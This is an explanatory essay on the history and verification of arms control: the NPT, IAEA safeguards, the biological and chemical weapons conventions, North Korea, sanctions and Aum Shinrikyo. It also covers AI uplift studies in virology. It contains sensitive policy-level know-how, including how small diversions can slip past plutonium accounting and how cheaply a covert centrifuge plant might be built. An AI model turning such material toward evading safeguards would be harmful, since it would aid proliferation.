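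A narrower criticism concerns the veto. Baruch's plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that this report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added the penalties, which gave Moscow an easy reason to object. But the veto probably did not decide the outcome. If a great power had seized the authority's plants, the others would have had to choose whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules.

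The first two explanations are compatible, since a government that distrusted the timetable had a reason to build its own bomb and, once it was building one, a reason to reject any timetable. American support may not have been firm either. The United States exploded two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical.

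### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT requires less of states than the Baruch Plan would have. States keep their own reactors and enrichment plants, and most of them promise not to make bombs and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, promise only not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it. A member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003.

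India has always objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The only other state that never joined, South Sudan, became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its export rules in 2008, several members complained that a state outside the treaty had obtained a benefit meant for those inside.

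But many states without the bomb gain from one another's promises not to build it, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. Vaynman and Volpe describe how West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But the officials also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would make an attack less likely.

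In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since some states chose not to build nuclear weapons because an ally protected them or because Washington or Moscow pressured them. But the treaty let those states forgo the weapons without having to wonder whether every neighbour was building them.

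Members review the treaty about every five years. The eleventh conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on inspected Iranian nuclear sites. The conference president did not put the text forward because there was no consensus. The United States then tried to preserve some agreed changes to the review process in a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

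The draft was already weak, having shrunk from 13 pages to eight. It had lost paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, apparently because Russia objected. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists some of the references that were removed, including those to no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and a halt in producing material for bombs.

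The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations. Members did not leave after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and the next conference is due in 2031. The damage is likely to be gradual. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that members still praise the treaty but do little to carry it out. Brazil, for example, has refused stricter inspections partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

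### How inspectors count plutonium

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount a state might be able to make one bomb from, allowing for losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think these amounts are too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium and later designs can use less.

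Safeguards are easiest to apply at ordinary power stations, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count exactly. A spent assembly from a large reactor contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a state would have to remove two to get a significant quantity. Inspectors can also put seals and cameras on the storage pool.

A reprocessing plant is much harder to check. It dissolves spent fuel in acid to separate the plutonium, and inspectors have to measure liquids and powders. They then calculate how much is missing:

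unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nobody has taken any plutonium, the true amount missing is zero, but measurement errors almost always make the calculated amount different. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent at reprocessing plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

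Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They should raise the alarm when more than 132 kilograms seem to be missing. If the operator steals 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 to 6 per cent. It would reach 95 per cent if the operator stole about 263 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

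Inspectors can account for the material every month instead. The plant then handles about 667 kilograms between counts, and the 1 per cent error is under 7 kilograms. If the operator takes 8 kilograms in one month, the alarm sounds about one time in three. But the operator can take 8 kilograms over a year by removing two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which barely raises the chance of an alarm. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, twelve counts a year give a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year. These figures are optimistic, because a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month.

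This has happened on a smaller scale. In 2003 Japan reported that its older plant at Tokai had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, about 3 per cent of the total. Officials later traced most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and better estimates, which left 59 kilograms, or seven significant quantities, unexplained. Nobody found evidence of theft. Because accounting alone cannot settle such questions, the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and unattended radiation detectors, and keeps inspectors at the largest plants around the clock. These measures are meant to detect anyone moving material by an unapproved route, which is easier to notice than a small discrepancy in the accounts.

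These checks apply to material that a state has declared. Iraq had run its secret bomb programme alongside inspected sites, so in 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that about 140 states have brought into force. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By wiping a wall with a cloth, they can detect particles of uranium enriched beyond the level the state has declared.

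Safeguards fit both theories well. Inspections have to be intrusive because civilian and military enrichment look alike, but they expose few other secrets because nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the army and the economy. Coe and Vaynman add that a ban on producing bomb material is easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs, because the material comes from a few large plants, while a bomb could be assembled at many different military bases. The NPT is not the hardest test of either theory, though, because the five nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors, and the IAEA does not count their warheads.

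### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and the United States agreed to a treaty without them because its military did not value biological weapons highly. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

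The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official texts, expanded its programme after signing. In the early 1970s the leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Several participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's first condition, the treaty had made a secret arsenal more valuable by removing the rival one, while the chance of detection stayed close to zero.

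Even an accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was complying with the ban on biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found that explanation plausible, though American intelligence suspected a leak. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and visiting researchers showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the wider weapons programme.

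Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. The visits soon failed. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and its officials demanded access to American and British sites in return, including those of drug companies with secrets to protect.

Treaty members meanwhile tried to write a verification protocol. After six years of talks, the chairman produced a draft of about 210 pages in 2001. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits, and an international team could have investigated suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the draft and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of companies and of the US biodefence programme.

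These objections closely match the two sides of the trade-off. A technician can sterilise a fermenter in hours and use it for vaccine the next day, so inspectors would have needed to come often and without warning. Biological weapons also have no equivalent of a significant quantity. With enough nutrients, a millionth of a gram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes a kilogram after 30 hours, so a state could destroy its stockpile before a visit and regrow it later from a frozen sample. And the United States did have secret projects near the line between defence and offence. That September the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet without its fuse and assembled a small germ plant from commercial parts. The government said both projects were defensive, but a rival's inspectors might have disagreed.

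Modern biotechnology is the only technology in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone that has a treaty. They count it in favour of their theory because compliance is so hard to verify. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since both a missing agreement and a weak one would support it. A more exact reading is that the theory predicts whether states will accept inspection, but is less useful for predicting whether they will sign a promise. States signed this treaty because many of them thought they were giving up little.

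Without inspections, states have to rely on intelligence, which often points to programmes that do not exist. In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton and Yassif cite a study of 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen probably never had a programme and three only considered one, so nearly half of the suspicions were probably mistaken. A false suspicion can prompt a rival to start its own programme.

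The convention has still had some effect. As far as anyone knows, no member has used biological weapons in war since it came into force. Lentzos (2016), in *Biology's Misuse Potential*, attributes this to a strong taboo and the difficulty of making a reliable weapon. She also points out that the victim of a biological attack might not realise they had been attacked, so the record is less reassuring than it looks.

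In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider verification again. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. As of 2026 the convention has no inspectorate, and its support office in Geneva employs about four people.

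### Inspecting the chemical industry

Like the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows dangerous substances only for permitted purposes and in suitable amounts. For example, it allows a waterworks to use chlorine but bans chlorine in barrel bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose and amount, it also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

Inspectors use three lists of chemicals to decide where to look first. The strictest covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, and limits each state to one tonne in total. The loosest includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics. States declare their weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspects them. In a normal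 year it visits about 240 of roughly 5,000 eligible industrial sites. An average site could wait 20 years for a visit, though inspectors go to the riskiest sites more often.

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors watched the destruction of the weapons, which took until July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention has produced a comparable result.

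A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop a request they consider abusive. In the treaty's almost 30 years, no member has requested such an inspection. An accuser would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and might reveal how its own spies had learned about the site.

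The Chemical Weapons Convention looks like a problem for Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because chemical factories are everywhere and a weapons plant can resemble a pesticide plant. They answer that armies used chemical weapons for only a few narrow tasks, so inspections threatened commercial secrets far more than military ones, and chemical companies helped design rules that protected those commercial secrets. This is plausible, but one could not have clearly told from the theory alone, in advance, that the narrow military role would outweigh the wide commercial one. Chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones, because a useful arsenal weighs tonnes and nerve agents leave traces in soil that rarely have an innocent explanation.

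Syria exposed a different weakness, that a state can join the convention without declaring all its chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people, by the American government's count. Under threat of American air strikes, and with Russian help, Syria joined the convention and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships had removed by June 2014. Its declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and had used sarin again in April 2017.

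The inspectors detected the cheating, but the members could not agree on a response. In November 2017 Russia vetoed a renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that assigned blame. The following year OPCW members voted to let the organisation assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States twice fired missiles at Syrian military sites, the second time with Britain and France, but the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities admitted inspectors, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, compared with the 26 the old government had declared.

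Coe and Vaynman's first condition assumes that a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement. A protector on the Security Council can make that loss much smaller. In the earlier example, if the cheat expects to lose only half of *S*, monitoring has to catch about 89 per cent of attempts instead of 39. Better inspection can partly make up for weak punishment, but if the cheat expects to lose less than 9, even perfect detection will not deter cheating.

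### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely in battle. The ban, a protocol to a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons, took effect in 1998. It now has about 110 parties, which may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone. The protocol provides no inspectors and does not expressly forbid states from developing or keeping the weapons.

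A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser for sale at arms fairs earlier that year, and the US Army was about to buy a laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sights. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had gathered doctors and military experts to study the injuries. The United States opposed a ban until shortly before the final conference, then changed its policy and cancelled its own weapon.

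Armies gave up very little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Rifles could already stop an enemy soldier, and blinding lasers would mainly have added the prospect of thousands of permanently blinded veterans. Every army's own troops faced the same injury, and the weapon was cheap enough to spread quickly. The protocol still allows the lasers that armies valued, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs. It also excuses blindness caused incidentally by the legitimate use of such lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

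Cheating also offered little advantage. A state could hide some blinding lasers, but it could not win a war with them, and hospitals would soon notice soldiers with the same unusual retinal burns. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *G* was so small that the agreement needed almost no monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe likewise place laser weapons among technologies whose military uses outsiders can recognise without inspections.

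## Closed and self-sufficient states, and groups outside any agreement

Self-sufficiency and absolute rule obstruct restrictions in different ways. Other countries have to bargain with a self-sufficient government over something it still wants, or try to contain it. Under absolute rule, a scientist who objects to a weapons programme or reveals it to outsiders can expect prison or death, so foreigners have to discover the programme for themselves, and few people inside the country can help them stop it.

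Even in a democracy, a whistle-blower may not get the government to give up a weapon. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons plant. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years and kept its bombs, but outsiders had good evidence of what it was making. No North Korean technician has made a similar disclosure. Outsiders learned in November 2010 that Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, had a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges because the government chose to show it to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker.

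### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea's official ideology, *juche*, roughly means self-reliance, but its nuclear programme began with foreign help. Soviet institutes trained its scientists from the 1950s, and the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor that started up at Yongbyon in 1965. Britain had published one of its reactor designs, which North Korean engineers adapted for a larger reactor that began running in 1986. This reactor ran on natural uranium, which the country mines, and used graphite, so it needed neither enriched fuel nor heavy water from abroad. It could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb.

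North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after Moscow promised it power reactors, which never arrived. When IAEA inspectors came in 1992, their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 the government announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

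The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA supervision and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return, an American-led group would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and begin to lift sanctions.

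The freeze lasted eight years. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller blames both sides for its collapse. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme, for which the Khan network supplied sample centrifuges. In late 2002 Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and its sixth, by far the most powerful, in September 2017.

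Despite its collapse, the agreement probably prevented more bombs than any later measure. American analysts estimated that North Korea's two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 34 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them.

### Sanctions, theft and protectors

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that watches for sanctions violations, lists ten Security Council resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In the same period, North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles. The early resolutions mainly covered arms, weapons-related goods and luxuries. The 2016 and 2017 resolutions targeted the whole economy by banning exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capping refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year. Recorded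 exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018.

These sanctions hurt North Korea enough that Kim Jong Un asked President Trump to lift most of them when they met in Hanoi in February 2019. In return, he offered to close facilities at Yongbyon. Trump wanted complete disarmament, and the talks failed.

Enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea has since weakened. A UN panel of experts had investigated violations since 2009, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, which expired on 30 April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team to take over the panel's work. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some council members feel the team lacks the authority of a council-appointed body. The council's sanctions committee for North Korea still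 had no chair in August 2026, because members could not agree on who should lead the council's committees. North Korea calls the monitoring team's work illegal, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*.

North Korea also earns money in ways that customs officers cannot see. The monitoring team found that North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion of cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion in a single theft from the exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US government put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). The US figure is about 70 per cent of what North Korea's recorded exports earned in 2016, although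 some of the stolen money is lost in laundering. North Korea uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and arms, and sends computer workers abroad to earn wages for the state.

North Korea has sent Russia troops, shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The trade in both directions violates UN resolutions that Russia voted for. South Korea believes that North Korea may soon complete its first nuclear-powered submarine, possibly with Russian technical help.

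China's support is more ambivalent. In early December 2026, days after inspecting an enrichment plant, Kim made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, notes that neither government's account of the talks mentioned denuclearisation, which has been missing from the accounts of all three of Kim's recent meetings with Xi Jinping. The Carnegie Endowment's Tong Zhao nevertheless sees a "quiet tug-of-war" between the two governments, because a stronger North Korean arsenal gives America's Asian allies a reason to arm.

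These relationships have reduced Kim's need for a deal with Washington. Trump sought a meeting in November 2026, and Kim did not reply. Experts quoted in The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) think he is very unlikely to respond until the United States moves towards recognising North Korea as a nuclear-armed state.

Estimates of North Korea's nuclear arsenal vary by a factor of about two. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and material for at least 30 more (The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*). In August Trump put the number at 57. South Korea's defence minister responded with a figure of 80 to 120 (The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026)), but later said he had been citing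 a private research institute (Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026)). Nobody outside the country knows how much uranium it has enriched. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and relies on satellite images, which in October showed another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant (The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026)).

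According to The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare*, Victor Cha, a former American negotiator, believes Kim wants an arsenal the size of Britain's or France's, each of which has more than 200 weapons. At ten new warheads a year, Kim would reach 200 in 2040. The new enrichment plants could bring that date forward.

North Korea was never self-sufficient in most things. When supplies of cheap Soviet oil and fertiliser stopped in the early 1990s, the economy collapsed, and a famine later in the decade killed hundreds of thousands of people. The country survived partly on foreign food aid, including American grain. China now accounts for well over 90 per cent of its recorded trade and supplies most of its oil. But North Korea had its own uranium, engineers and machine tools, so it was close to self-sufficient in making bomb material.

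Absolute rule and Chinese and Russian protection explain the failure of sanctions on North Korea better than autarky does. China could have put enormous pressure on North Korea, but it feared the state's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. The North Korean government also survived the famine of the 1990s, a hardship that would bring down most elected governments.

### Building centrifuges without help

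Other states could become self-sufficient in bomb material. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He studied about 20 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of 20 had no outside help. The counts may differ because a country can receive some help and still use few resources.

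Some teams were tiny. Australia's programme started in the 1960s with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Small teams that began with the simple Soviet design often had a working machine within a year or two. A full plant takes more people. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. It would also be extremely hard to detect.

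Kemp wants governments to keep export controls, which still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and force a state to spend time solving problems that a supplier would otherwise solve for it. But he thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want a bomb, such as fear of attack or a desire for status. Most of the countries in his study, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

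His findings are weaker evidence about poor countries than about rich ones, because many of the successful programmes belonged to advanced industrial states. Enriching uranium is also only part of making a bomb. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) examined 17 serious attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

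Hymans attributes this slowdown to personal rule. A weapons project needs experts who can make technical decisions and report failures, but a dictator who can override every institution tends to interfere and to promote flatterers. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. China succeeded in nine years because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from Mao's politics.

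With only 17 cases, other explanations are hard to exclude. Export controls grew stricter over the same decades, although Hymans replies that they were feeble until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. A project's success can also make its management look good in hindsight. And North Korea got its bomb under one of the world's most personal dictatorships. Still, his evidence suggests that absolute rule can make a weapons programme less likely to succeed, as well as harder to stop.

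Kemp partly agrees, saying in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed for this reason. Export controls add to the problems of a badly run programme, so they probably work better against incompetent governments than capable ones.

### The states that never started

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes already under way. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the states that sanctions deterred. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American penalties for seeking a bomb much more credible. A leader whose country relied on American trade or protection could foresee these penalties and decide not to begin. The leaders who went ahead were mostly those whose countries had little of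 either to lose.

Suppose that 20 states are considering building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States, and the threat of sanctions deters 14 of them. The other one thinks the United States is bluffing, starts a programme and gives it up when sanctions arrive. The five states that do not depend on the United States all start programmes and are sanctioned, and only one of them gives in. Sanctions therefore succeed in only two of the six cases where they are imposed, or 33 per cent, but 16 of the 20 states, or 80 per cent, end up without a bomb. If the United States stopped using sanctions because of the lower figure, many of the 14 deterred states might start programmes.

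The higher figure assumes that all 20 states would have pursued a bomb without the threat. If ten of the 14 would have abstained anyway, the threat stopped only six of the ten that were serious, or 60 per cent. Nobody can observe what those states would have done, so Nicholas Miller of Brown University compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that dependence on the United States made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions was credible. He also notes that nearly a dozen nations started programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since. Some of that decline must have other causes, because most states joined the NPT in the same period and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies.

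South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes despite depending on American protection, and both gave them up under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that the threat of sanctions can also halt a programme in progress, provided that the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the threat. This is an argument for keeping potential proliferators inside the world economy, because a country that has already lost its trade and allies has much less to lose by seeking a bomb.

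### South Africa and Libya

South Africa built nuclear bombs while other countries were isolating it. The white-minority government had its own uranium and enrichment process. In the mid-1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo. Isolation may have made the bomb more attractive, because the government feared Soviet-backed forces in the region and expected no ally to help it. The government had completed six bombs by 1989. White South Africans could vote, but the government kept the programme secret from them, so elections did not restrain it.

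F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and soon ordered the destruction of its nuclear bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to restore the country's foreign relations. Some historians think that his government also did not want a future black-majority government to inherit the weapons. He told parliament about the programme only in 1993, after the bombs were gone. IAEA inspectors spent months comparing the country's stock of enriched uranium with old operating records and found no evidence that it had hidden any. Sanctions contributed at most indirectly, since their main target was apartheid. The case suggests that even an isolated state may disarm when a new leader thinks the country is safer and sees more to gain from trade than from weapons.

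Libya depended on oil exports, which made it much more vulnerable to sanctions than a self-sufficient state. UN and American sanctions over the bombing of an airliner in 1988 had damaged its economy. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and long-range missiles. He had bought enrichment equipment from the Khan network, but much of it was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to collect it. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

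In 2011 rebels rose against Gaddafi, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it, and North Korean officials have cited his fate many times since. Libya's programme was so far from producing a bomb that keeping it would probably not have saved him. But a leader deciding whether to disarm may give more weight to the fact that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after disarming than to how little his programme had achieved.

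Miller draws a general lesson from this. Sanctions give a government a reason to stop only if stopping ends them. Let *V* be the value of the bomb to a ruler, *C* the cost of sanctions, *p* the chance of suffering them if the programme continues and *q* the chance of suffering them after giving it up. The ruler gains by stopping when:

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *V*

If *V* is 6, *C* is 10 and *p* is 1, a ruler who fully trusts the promise of relief (*q* = 0) should stop, but one who sees an even chance that sanctions will continue (*q* = 0.5) should not, because the left side falls to 5. Either doubling the cost of sanctions or making the promise more believable would restore the incentive to stop. Miller lists several events that made American promises less believable, including Libya's fate and the American withdrawal in 2018 from a nuclear agreement that Iran was complying with. He recommends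 involving Congress early, so that the next administration is less likely to abandon a deal, and making sanctions relief fast and substantial.

### Laws and searches aimed at groups

A terrorist group signs no treaties and has no trade to lose, but it has to live and buy supplies in some country. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin in the early 1990s, Japan had no law that specifically prohibited making it. Japan passed one in April 1995, a month after the cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground.

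Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, was meant to close such gaps everywhere. It requires states to outlaw nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for non-state groups, refuse to help those groups, account for and guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. Governments report their progress to a committee of the council, which can arrange help for those that lack trained officials or equipment.

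Nearly every state has submitted at least one report, but a report may describe laws that nobody enforces. The committee does not inspect countries, the resolution sets no penalties, and each government decides what counts as "appropriate" and "effective" protection. The resolution is therefore weakest in countries whose governments are unwilling or unable to police their own territory, which is where a group would most like to settle.

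Governments can also intercept materials on the way to a buyer. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded the *So San* in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The ship was bound for Yemen, whose government had bought the missiles legally, and the United States let it continue. Five months later President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, which more than 100 governments have since endorsed.

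The initiative gives nobody new legal powers. On the high seas, a warship normally needs permission from the country where a vessel is registered, so the United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other popular registries that commit them to answer boarding requests within hours. A port state has more freedom to search ships. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship on its way to the canal and found Cuban missile parts and two fighter jets under 10,000 tonnes of sugar. North Korea can avoid such searches by transferring cargo between ships at sea or by using its land borders with China and Russia.

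Interdiction works best against a programme that needs many shipments. If officials have a 20 per cent chance of catching each shipment, independently of the others, a buyer that needs ten has only an 11 per cent chance of receiving them all at the first attempt, while a buyer that needs one has an 80 per cent chance. A nuclear programme that imports its equipment needs many shipments, but a group that wants a sample of a pathogen needs only one. Neither laws nor searches at sea can stop a group from collecting a sample from nature.

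### Aum Shinrikyo and the missing skill

Aum's attempt to spread anthrax failed even though the cult had money and access to suppliers. It had thousands of followers and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its front companies legally bought laboratory equipment and chemicals, and it bought a military helicopter from Russia. Police were reluctant to investigate because it was a registered religion. In the summer of 1993, its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and officials did not discover the cause until years later.

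Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned former members for a 2011 study, found that the cult lacked practical skill in biology. Much of this skill is tacit, so people can't buy it or learn it from a textbook and must work alongside someone who already has it. The cult's organisation made matters worse, because its leader, Shoko Asahara, gave jobs to people he trusted, and secrecy prevented members from consulting outside specialists who could have spotted their errors. Hymans finds the same faults in dictators' nuclear programmes, and he thinks it a fantasy that terrorists could build a nuclear bomb by themselves.

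Aum did better with chemistry, where it had more capable staff. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, but the attack injured thousands of people, so a group can do serious harm without matching an army's skill.

AI models might now supply some of the missing expertise. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site ran a harder test, a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The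 AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of uncertainty included no benefit.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about today's much stronger models. In 2026, The Decoder reported that AI can now coach amateur virologists. The trial also tested beginners, whereas a group like Aum would start with trained scientists, who may be better at recognising and using good advice.

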